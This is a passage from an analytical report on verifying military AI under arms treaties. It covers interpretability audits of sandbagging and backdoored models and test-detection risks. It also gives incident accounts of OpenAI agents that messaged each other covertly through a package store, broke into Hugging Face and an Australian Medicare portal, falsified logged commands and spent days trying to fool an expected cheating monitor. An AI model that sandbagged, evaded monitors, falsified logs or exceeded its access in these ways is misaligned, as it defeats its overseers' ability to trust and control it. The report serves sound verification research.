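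Probes were probably the best method in the first phase. The blue team built them from activations recorded while a model followed instructions to play an honest or a dishonest character. Scores were clearly higher for one sandbagger across many tests, but the harmless habits also raised scores, and the probes failed on the other sandbagger. The team didn't know which readings to trust and made little use of them, even the correct ones. Inspectors reporting to a government would have the same trouble, because they would need reasons that somebody else could check.

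Retraining worked much better. When the blue team trained the first sandbagger on one correct answer from the test, its full performance returned. The team ran out of time to try this on the task the second one was sandbagging, but the researchers later confirmed that it would have worked. Retraining also raised an honest model's accuracy on one test by ten percentage points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

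This would not matter for some commitments. If a treaty banned models from having a certain ability, inspectors could retrain a copy of the model and measure what it could do, without working out why it had scored badly before. They would need permission to retrain it and a set of correct answers to train it on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the hidden abilities of their sandbagging models may have been easier to recover than those of real ones.

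The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Some features in the sandbaggers looked suspicious, including one for admitting possible errors. But in an ordinary Llama model given the same tests, the most active feature concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor who didn't know which models were sandbagging could have mistaken this for a sign of it.

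### Can the tools certify a rival's model?

The argument that they can't has four premises:

1. Researchers have validated the tools on behaviours that they already knew about.
2. The builder chooses the model's architecture and training, and can rehearse against any tool it knows.
3. It is harder to show that a behaviour is absent than that it is present.
4. Experts don't agree on what counts as proof.

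If all four hold, a clean inspection result says little about a model whose builder wanted to deceive the inspectors.

Researchers have validated interpretability tools mostly on planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that the results can vary a great deal with how researchers train the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for unintended faults, but it matters less in arms control, where an inspector is mainly looking for something the builder put there on purpose. However, a behaviour planted by a few researchers may not resemble one planted by a ministry with a large budget and several years to work on it.

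A larger body of evidence comes from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, which began funding teams in 2020 to detect "Trojans", hidden functions that stay dormant until a particular input sets them off. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that reducing the threat is feasible but not simple. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models, when the detector had reference models for comparison. Working backwards to find the input that sets off the function took more computing but was arguably the most successful method. Detectors designed for images often failed on language, and detecting Trojans in large language models remains an unsolved problem. The drone's vision model is therefore a more promising subject for inspection than a language model at headquarters.

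The programme also found that ordinary training can produce similar weaknesses by accident. If inspectors found an input that made the drone select a person, the danger would be real, but they could not be sure that the builder had planted the weakness.

### What a builder's control allows

The premise about the builder's control is the strongest of the four. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can hide a behaviour from every efficient test, even one with full access to the model, though the full-access result covers only certain simple types of network. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the builder gains no cryptographic advantage if the hidden behaviour enters the model only through the labels on its training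 examples. An inspector with full access and as many labelled examples as the builder used could then work out what triggers the behaviour. But the proof assumes that the inspector already has those examples, and it doesn't cover how to notice that a hidden behaviour exists. A state that trains its own model could also introduce hidden behaviour by means other than labels.

Inspectors could make rehearsal less useful by keeping their tests secret or choosing them at random. IARPA's programme similarly tested teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. In a treaty inspection, the state would first deposit a hash of its model, so that it couldn't adapt the model afterwards. The inspectors would then draw their tools by lot. If the builder had prepared for 15 of 20 tools and the inspectors drew four, they would have a 72 per cent chance of drawing at least one it had not prepared for.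 The real figure would probably be lower, because similar tools tend to have similar weaknesses.

Keeping the tools secret creates a new problem, however, because a state would want to examine them to make sure they didn't collect its secrets, just as the Soviet Union could take apart the American neutron detectors. A reasonable compromise would let the state study the software in advance, but not the images the inspectors planned to use or the layers they planned to read.

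Training records would help more. Baker and colleagues point out that governments may want to know a model's training history as well as how it behaves. Inspectors could check a small model's history by retraining it from the declared data, code and random numbers and seeing whether they got nearly the same weights. A vision model small enough for a drone takes roughly four hours to train on a single AI chip. If the weights nearly matched, any behaviour planted through labels would have to be in the declared data, where inspectors could look for it. At five seconds an image, one person could look through 118,000 labelled images in about four working weeks. The inspectors might still miss the planted labels even after seeing them, and the army might refuse to share the images because they can expose its intelligence sources.

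Repeating the entire training of a large language model would cost far too much, so inspectors would have to repeat randomly chosen parts of it. They could also question the people who did the work. *Mechanisms* describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for verifying claims about models, among other things. If someone deliberately planted a hidden behaviour, that person may be easier to find than the behaviour itself.

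The parties could also limit the builder's choices by agreeing on a small, published architecture for the function they want to regulate. Inspectors could then train several hundred clean models of the same design as the reference set that weight analysis needs. The army might have to accept a less accurate drone, and it would have good reason to object if its rival could practise against the same design. The parties may not need interpretability to verify a promise that a person approves each attack, because a few lines of ordinary code can check for an approval and inspectors can read them. They need it only when a commitment concerns something the neural network itself does, such as recognising people.

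### How much a clean result is worth

A clean audit might do little to change an inspector's mind. As a rough calculation, suppose inspectors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model contains a forbidden behaviour, and their audit never gives a false alarm. If the audit finds hidden behaviours 58 per cent of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result lowers their estimate to about 10 per cent. If it finds them only 22 per cent of the time, as with the hardest models, the estimate falls to about 16 per cent.

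Repeating the audit would not reliably find every hidden behaviour. The AuditBench agent found some behaviours in nearly every run and others in hardly any. With chat alone, it found a bias in favour of animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found the scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on one group of models. If a rival's hidden behaviour resembled the scepticism, ten independent attempts would have roughly an even chance of finding it, compared with about 92 per cent if each attempt had a 22 per cent chance of success.

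Arms inspectors have never proved that violations are absent, and under Nitze's standard they only have to find the important ones in time. Defenders of interpretability tools can fairly cite this standard, but it is easier to meet with missiles. The inspectors at Soviet bases knew how many neutrons an SS-20 gave off, whereas nobody can say in advance what an unknown behaviour will look like inside a network. A narrow commitment reduces this difficulty. Inspectors who need to know whether a model selects people can design probes, images and steering experiments for that purpose, and they will do better than inspectors searching for anything the builder might have hidden.

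### What experts would accept as proof

Experts disagree first about whether interpretability tools meet basic scientific standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether others can disprove their claims, reproduce their results and use them to predict behaviour. None meets all three standards. Probes clearly meet only the reproducibility standard, which sparse autoencoders fail. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers a circuit explanation filed with a regulator. It varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, using only options an expert could defend, and concluded that the circuit evidence did not hold up under these changes. A state accused on the basis of a circuit diagram could therefore have its own experts make different, equally defensible choices and produce a diagram that cleared it.

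Common ways of checking an explanation can also leave its main assumption untested. When researchers replace activations at one point in a model and the answer changes, they often conclude that they have found the route the model took to its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) notes that the effect may have travelled along a parallel or normally inactive path. Its main review covered only ten deliberately chosen studies, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

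Some of the disagreement is philosophical and concerns what makes an explanation good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes two views. On the realist view, a network carries out one particular procedure, and a good explanation identifies it. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps with a concrete task. The paper argues that even the pragmatic test can mislead without a proper comparison, such as running the same analysis where there is nothing to find. Its title alludes to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to detect activity in a dead salmon. For an inspector, this would mean running every tool on models known to have no hidden behaviour and reporting how often it raised a false alarm.

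Fujimoto and Benz want evidence that the whole AI expert community would accept. Two governments could accept less, as the American and Soviet negotiators did when they agreed on a 50 per cent margin for the neutron readings. For AI, each side could plant behaviours in a set of test models, mix in some clean ones and have the other side's inspectors examine them all with an agreed tool, its settings fixed in advance. Both governments would then know how often the tool found a planted behaviour and how often it wrongly flagged a clean model. These figures would apply only to the kinds of behaviour that both sides had been willing to plant, and a government that meant to cheat would keep its best method out of the exercise.

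Proving that a behaviour is present requires much less agreement about theory. In the AuditBench case of the models biased against AI regulation, the agent used the SAE only to decide what to ask about, and the bias then showed in the model's answers. Inspectors could use the tools on the drone in the same way. If a probe and a steering experiment suggest that its model selects people in a certain kind of scene, the inspectors can show it such scenes while both sides watch. If it selects the people, both sides can see this without having to accept a circuit diagram. Even if it doesn't, the suspicious readings could entitle the inspectors to see more, just as a neutron reading outside the agreed margin obliged the Soviet side to open the canister.

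## From the model to the deployed agent

Even if inspectors could prove that a language model at an army headquarters contains no forbidden behaviour, the army could still change the rest of the deployed agent. A hash of the model would still match, but the agent might now do something the inspectors had ruled out. (AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap is a separate problem, because it concerned how auditors used their own tools.)

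### Six changes that leave the weights alone

In a hypothetical brigade headquarters, a model reads intelligence reports and drone pictures and drafts a list of targets. A second agent checks the list for errors. An officer approves each entry, and a clerk sends it to an artillery battery. The army has made six true claims about this arrangement to inspectors. Each change below starts from the original arrangement and makes one claim false.

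| Part | Change | Claim that becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The model must list every vehicle within a kilometre of a rocket launch | The agent proposes a vehicle only if there is evidence against that vehicle |
| Retrieved data | Someone files a mistaken report that a farm's trucks carry ammunition | The agent proposes no civilian trucks |
| Tools | The army adds a messaging program so that the agent can ask the battery about its stocks | The agent has no means of contacting the battery |
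| Permissions | The agent's account, which could only draft entries, can now also mark them as approved | Only an officer can approve an entry |
| Other agents | The checking agent starts to read the first agent's reasoning | Two agents assess each target independently |
| Human approval rule | Entries go to the battery unless the officer objects within 60 seconds | A person approves every target |

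Inspectors who examined only the weights would miss all six changes. If they also traced the command path to the guns, as in the CSET proposal, they would still miss the first two, because the officer still makes the final decision. The last change matters most to a promise of human control, and it might take only one line in a settings file.

Inspectors can't test every combination. If each of the six parts had only four possible settings, the same weights could run in 4,096 different agents. Inspectors would do better to test the configuration the army uses and then check that the army keeps using it.

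OpenAI has published preliminary results from a test of how often a model breaks into computer systems outside its assigned task. Running the model with the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI gives its customers, instead of the lighter instructions it uses in research, could cut the rate by more than 99 per cent. OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. But a state that chose both for an inspection could make a model look far safer than it would be in the field.

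### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI designed that test after its own agents attacked another company. In July 2026 it was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one, but they shared a store of software packages, and some began leaving messages for one another there. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

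Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted information about the program that would score their work, rather than the answers to the exercises.

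Several parts in the table contributed. The agents had a tool for installing software, which they turned into a message board and a way onto the internet. They also shared one login for the package store, and in June some agents had used it to gain administrator powers. A list of an agent's tools and permissions is therefore only a starting point for working out what it can do.

The agents had retrieved a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that a program would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had installed no such check. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a shortcut that would have earned them full marks, but they spent the following days looking for ways to fool the check they expected.

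Messages from other agents spread the attack. Early on 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share rose rapidly to more than 90 per cent. The investigators used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, but didn't have time to check the results carefully. The AI classified 25 of the agents as having received an assignment from another agent or as dividing up work with one. An inspector who tested one agent alone would have seen none of these exchanges.

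The weights mattered too. OpenAI had trained the main model while agents were already using improvised message boards, and it later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased during training. A good audit of the model might have revealed this tendency, but it could not have shown that the package store would let 1,200 agents act on it together.

### What the investigation depended on

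Wijk and colleagues agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published on 26 August. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for the data they wanted.

The investigators' first sets of data were badly incomplete. By the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which record everything an agent did and its written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked in their data for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30 per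 cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a broader set. On the third visit, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their data, but because the transcripts had gaps, they had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity.

The gap was measurable only because there were two separate records, the board and the transcripts. An arms inspector with a single archive from a defence ministry could not make that comparison. The 285 transcripts were incomplete even though the company that supplied them was trying to help, so an incomplete archive is not in itself evidence of cheating.

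The records were also unreliable in places. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an earlier search for deception had missed them, and the investigators discovered them only on the third visit. They found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting older entries, but they couldn't rule it out.

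OpenAI's own report is more reassuring, saying that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is consistent with the investigators' finding only if OpenAI meant that existing entries weren't changed, or was referring to a different set of logs. Either way, an unaltered log can contain a false entry, just as a hashed record of an operator's approval can be false.

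Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents once missed a large amount of data and once invented differences between two datasets, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. Two rival governments would have to agree on whose AI should read the logs, and each would suspect the other's choice.

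OpenAI also set the period and the questions for the investigation. The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. In September, Fortune (2026) described an earlier episode in which agents had used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose it. Outside researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site, and inferred that employees probably knew about it. The evidence is circumstantial, but it shows how a sound investigation of one week can miss relevant events that happened earlier.

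The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Inspectors with a treaty right of entry would depend less on the goodwill of those they inspect.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed the intruder and announced the breach on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. Nobody noticed a less dramatic case a few weeks earlier.

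Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia found a way into a government statistics portal after the portal denied it access to some information. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Ministers called the impact minor.

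Documents released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes, give the dates in Australian time:

- On 19 June the agent entered the portal.
- By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review covering "billions" of past agent runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address for tip-offs from the public.
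- On 11 September the agency's staff saw the email.
- On 19 September the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

OpenAI started that review because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems did not detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

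The two cases differ mainly in whether anyone knew what to look for. After Hugging Face raised the alarm, investigators could concentrate on a few days, one type of exercise and one package store. The Medicare breach was a single event among billions of runs, and the records of it were useless until someone searched them. By October OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 processors, which cost more than $500,000 a day. An army that kept perfect logs but never searched them could truthfully tell inspectors that it knew of no violations.

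OpenAI cooperated in both cases, the systems were civilian, and the investigators had records that a defence ministry might withhold or falsify. The 90 per cent coverage and the 54-day delay are therefore not valid estimates for a hostile inspection under an arms treaty. But the cases do show what investigators needed even when the owner was willing to help.

### What an audit of an agent needs

An auditor first has to know which version of the agent was running. *Clawed and Dangerous*, a 2026 paper on agent security, gives an example log entry for an agent reading one file. The entry records the model, the version of the surrounding software, the session, the step in the agent's plan and the permission the agent used. With such entries, an auditor could check which actions relied on a particular permission after the plan had changed. The operator of a classified system could disclose the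 version fairly safely, as a hash or a signed statement from the hardware.

The logs must also be complete and tamper-evident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record an agent's inputs, actions, results and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Each entry can contain a hash of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an earlier entry breaks the chain. The owner could still rebuild the chain, so someone else must hold a recent hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes putting such evidence on a blockchain. An army could instead send one hash a day to a treaty organisation.

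Agents themselves could also tamper with the log. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that prevent this, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). The paper also warns that a complete log is a valuable target for thieves, because it may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning and any personal data it retrieved. At a headquarters, the log would include intelligence reports and plans. The operator of a classified system could therefore hand over the hashes, and perhaps a few redacted entries chosen by inspectors, but almost certainly not the full log.

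Auditors need records of tool calls to learn what the agent did, as opposed to what it wrote. Because some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands, the safest check is to compare the agent's record with one kept by the system that receives the commands. In the brigade example, the battery would log each order it received. If the agent's log contained 40 approved targets and the battery's log contained 43 orders, the army would have to explain the three extra orders. It could show inspectors the numbers and times while hiding the coordinates. The comparison fails if both logs pass through software that the agent can reach, or if the army falsifies both.

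The transcripts from OpenAI had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from clues such as clock readings in the text. In their tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. An error of 12 seconds hardly matters in the history of an attack lasting several days, but inspectors who wanted to know whether an officer had spent nine seconds or twenty on a target would need the original times.

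A configuration history lists every change to the six parts in the table, when it was made and who authorised it. The army probably keeps something like this already, because its engineers need it to fix faults. The history is as sensitive as any other operating rules, but the army could hash each part separately, as with the CSET zones. Inspectors would then need to read the approval rule only once, at the start.

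Finally, auditors need to talk to the people who run the agent. OpenAI's researchers explained how they had assembled the data, which wasn't clear from the files alone. The investigators also thought until their third visit that one agent's name referred to a phase of a project. In the brigade, only the officer could explain why she approved 40 targets and rejected none. Interviews are probably the hardest evidence for an operator doing classified work to supply, because a ministry can cover a screen but can't control everything an officer might reveal. If she rehearses her answers with a superior, her testimony becomes unreliable.

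A supplier could fill few of these gaps. Under the Singapore document, whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents and organisations is responsible for keeping records consistent across them. On a classified network, the military normally runs that software, even when a company's classifiers check some of the requests.

### When a changed system needs a new inspection

A repair can make an inspection result out of date as easily as an upgrade can. OpenAI's experience in early July is an example. Its security staff had received an alert on 27 June and traced it to agents using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the exercise did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this episode among several missed warnings. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff found that agents had gained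 administrator-level control of it. They spent two days closing the known routes and let the exercises resume on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found another way out through a different flaw.

An inspector who had checked only the repairs on 7 July could have confirmed that they worked, but the agents were out a day later because nobody had examined the whole system again. OpenAI now says that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

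Replacing the model isn't enough either, because the new model can use material the old one left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. If the brigade installed a new model that had passed every test, inspectors would still have to examine any notes, files and instructions left by the old one, along with the new weights.

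The system can become unsafe even if its owner changes nothing. Also on 19 July, agents exploited a recently published flaw in the operating system of the machine they were running on. An approval step that was secure when inspectors certified it could become easy to bypass once somebody published a similar flaw.

The parties to an agreement could sort changes to a deployed agent by the claim they affect. Any change to the approval rule, to permissions or to a tool that can reach a weapon would require a new inspection before use. New weights or instructions would require the army to repeat an agreed set of tests. The data the agent retrieves changes by the hour, so inspectors could only sample it afterwards. Because small changes can add up, inspectors would also need to review the whole system periodically, perhaps every six months, and after any serious incident.

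The workload would be manageable only if most changes fell outside the first group. Suppose an army has 40 brigade headquarters and each changes its agent once a week, for a total of 2,080 changes a year. If 5 per cent of them affect approval, permissions or a path to a weapon, inspectors would have to make 104 visits a year, or two a week. If headquarters staff could alter permissions whenever they liked, there might be several times as many visits. An army could reduce the number by fixing the approval rule centrally and letting brigades edit only the instructions and data, which would also suit commanders who want the same rules in every brigade.

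Updates in the field are harder to handle, because a unit under attack can't wait for an inspector. The agreement might allow an emergency change if the army first deposited a hash of the new configuration and then opened it to inspection within 14 days. But if the change removed the requirement for the officer's approval, inspectors might not find out until two weeks after the first attacks. A unit whose communications had failed also couldn't deposit the hash.

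## What tests and records show about a weapon's behaviour

If an army must repeat a set of tests whenever it changes an AI system, both sides need to know what a pass would prove. Tests show how a weapon behaved on a range, and records show how people used it in the field. Inspectors can use both without understanding the model inside. But armies design their tests and records for their own purposes, whereas a rival would be using them to check compliance.

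### How the Pentagon tests autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires a weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers check the hardware and software, and the armed services test the weapon during development and again in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon changes later, they test it again to make sure its critical safety features still work.

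Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships. The deputy secretary can waive the review, but not the testing, if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

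The directive applies only to weapons, so a model that drafts target lists at a brigade headquarters probably falls outside it, even if those lists determine what the guns hit.

These rules may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a revision that would compress testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgment.

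The Pentagon also has fewer people to check the tests. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for major weapons and gives a second opinion on the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the office also lost the support of a research institute that had done much of its analysis.

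*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that the testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. GAO found that the cuts streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Former officials told Defense One that the testing office's second opinions might get worse without making the weapons less safe, since the armed services still run their own tests.

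Less is certain about what happens after a system enters service. In October 2026 GAO reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once troops were using it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still arrange monitoring.

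### What a rival would want to know

An owner tests whether a weapon does what its commanders want. The main thing the directive seeks to prevent is an "unintended engagement", an attack on something that commanders or operators didn't mean to hit. If an army wanted its drones to attack without an operator's approval, and they did so flawlessly, they would do well in such a test even though the army would be breaking a promise of human control.

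The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software to correct mistakes. The weapon's owner wants it to pass this test, but a rival worried about overnight updates would want it to fail.

A rival should also read the rules themselves rather than rely on official summaries. In June 2026 a Pentagon official claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when US forces use autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive defines autonomous weapons and explains how officials can approve them. It does not require a human operator in the loop, though the official's claim may describe American practice.

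Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that armies need to be able to test their suppliers' claims independently. A rival, with less reason to trust the builder, would need at least the same ability. It would want to choose some of the scenarios, pick the test weapons from ordinary units and count the failures itself.

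### How many clean trials are enough

Imagine that inspectors watch a small attack drone make n simulated attacks, and it waits for approval every time. If its true chance of attacking without approval is p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The inspectors want to know how large p could be without making their clean result surprising. By convention, they set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

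p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a weapon's true failure rate were above 3/n, it would get through n independent tests without a failure less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

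At 100 trials a day, the trials in the last row would take 300 days. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. If the army changed the drone's software during testing, the inspectors would have to start again unless they could show that the change didn't affect the approval step.

Negotiators would have to choose an acceptable error rate. The directive gives no figure and requires only "sufficient confidence" and risks at "acceptable levels". Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish the error rates they will accept and how suppliers should test for them. Publishing these rates would also help a rival check compliance, but an army might not want to disclose how much error it accepts in its weapons.

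If inspectors can read the approval code, they can avoid most of this work and use the trials only to test the neural network that identifies trucks.

### When the trials differ from the war

The rule of three counts independent trials, and test programmes rarely supply as many as they seem to. Suppose engineers build 300 scenes and make 100 versions of each by changing the light or the camera angle. That gives 30,000 trials. But if the drone handles one version of a scene correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too. A standard correction for m similar trials in each group is

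effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 to 1. With m at 100 and ρ at 0.5, the 30,000 trials are worth about 594. The upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

Test conditions also have to match those in the field. Suppose the drone never fails in clear weather but fails once in every 100 attacks in fog, and 5 per cent of its wartime attacks take place in fog. Its overall failure rate is then 5 in 10,000. A test held entirely in clear weather would find no failures, however long it lasted. An enemy who learned of this weakness would use smoke to make the drone fail more often.

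Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable, and the directive encourages it. But the results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces combat conditions, which testers have to check with real flights.

Under Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, the Pentagon will also use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which ones to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat provides realistic conditions, but mistakes are hard to count there. A drone that destroys a farmer's truck may be recorded as having destroyed an army truck, and unless someone investigates on the ground, the error improves the weapon's score.

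### Volkswagen's test detector

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. That assumption failed badly with the diesel cars Volkswagen sold in the United States from 2008. Their software detected official emissions tests using the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, the car sits on rollers and its wheels turn while nobody steers, which almost never happens on a road. The software ran the pollution controls fully when it detected a test and cut them back on the road.

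In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The two Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it harder to blame the instruments or to argue that no diesel could comply.

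The researchers exposed the cheating by measuring the same cars in two settings and comparing the results, and did not need to read the software. More laboratory tests would not have exposed it, because even thirty thousand clean runs on the rollers would have shown only that the cars rarely failed there.

Volkswagen blamed their measurements on technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the cars again and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted cheating only in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 models. The cheating had lasted about seven years, which would have been far too long to meet Nitze's standard if the cars had been weapons.

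A drone could detect a test more easily than a car could. Its satellite navigation would show that it was over a known test range, and its electronics might register that the warhead was a dummy. A builder would need only a few lines of code to make the drone wait for approval whenever it detected either sign. Inspectors could respond by choosing the place themselves, supplying false navigation signals and making the dummy look real to the electronics, but they would have to guess every clue the builder had used.

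Watching a drone in combat would be the equivalent of the road tests that researchers in West Virginia ran on Volkswagen cars. The researchers could obtain a car and drive it anywhere, but nobody can borrow a rival's drone to test. The nearest substitutes are wreckage, captured drones and engagement records, most of which become available only after a war has started.

### Language models that notice a test

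Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector deliberately, but large language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues mixed test questions with records of real use and asked models which was which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

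A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They gave models opportunities to break rules covertly, for example by withholding information from the user. Training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid such behaviour reduced it from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they believed they were being tested. When the researchers manipulated this belief, they found that models misbehaved less if they thought they were in a test. They could not rule out that test awareness had caused part of the apparent improvement.

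Later that month, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested about 13 per cent of the time in conversations run by an automated auditor. The figure counts only what the model wrote, so it may have noticed more often. More recent agents have gone beyond noticing tests. Those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 spent days trying to get around a cheating check that OpenAI hadn't installed.

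For an inspector, test awareness shrinks the useful sample. If a model recognises a share a of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining trials reveal anything about its conduct elsewhere. With no failures, the upper bound becomes

3 / ((1 − a) × n)

If the model recognises 80 per cent of the trials as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is five times as high, so 30,000 trials without a failure support a claim of about 1 in 2,000. If it recognises them all, the trials provide no bound. Inspectors can only estimate the share it recognises, because a model doesn't have to write down what it has noticed and interpretability tools don't yet measure this reliably.

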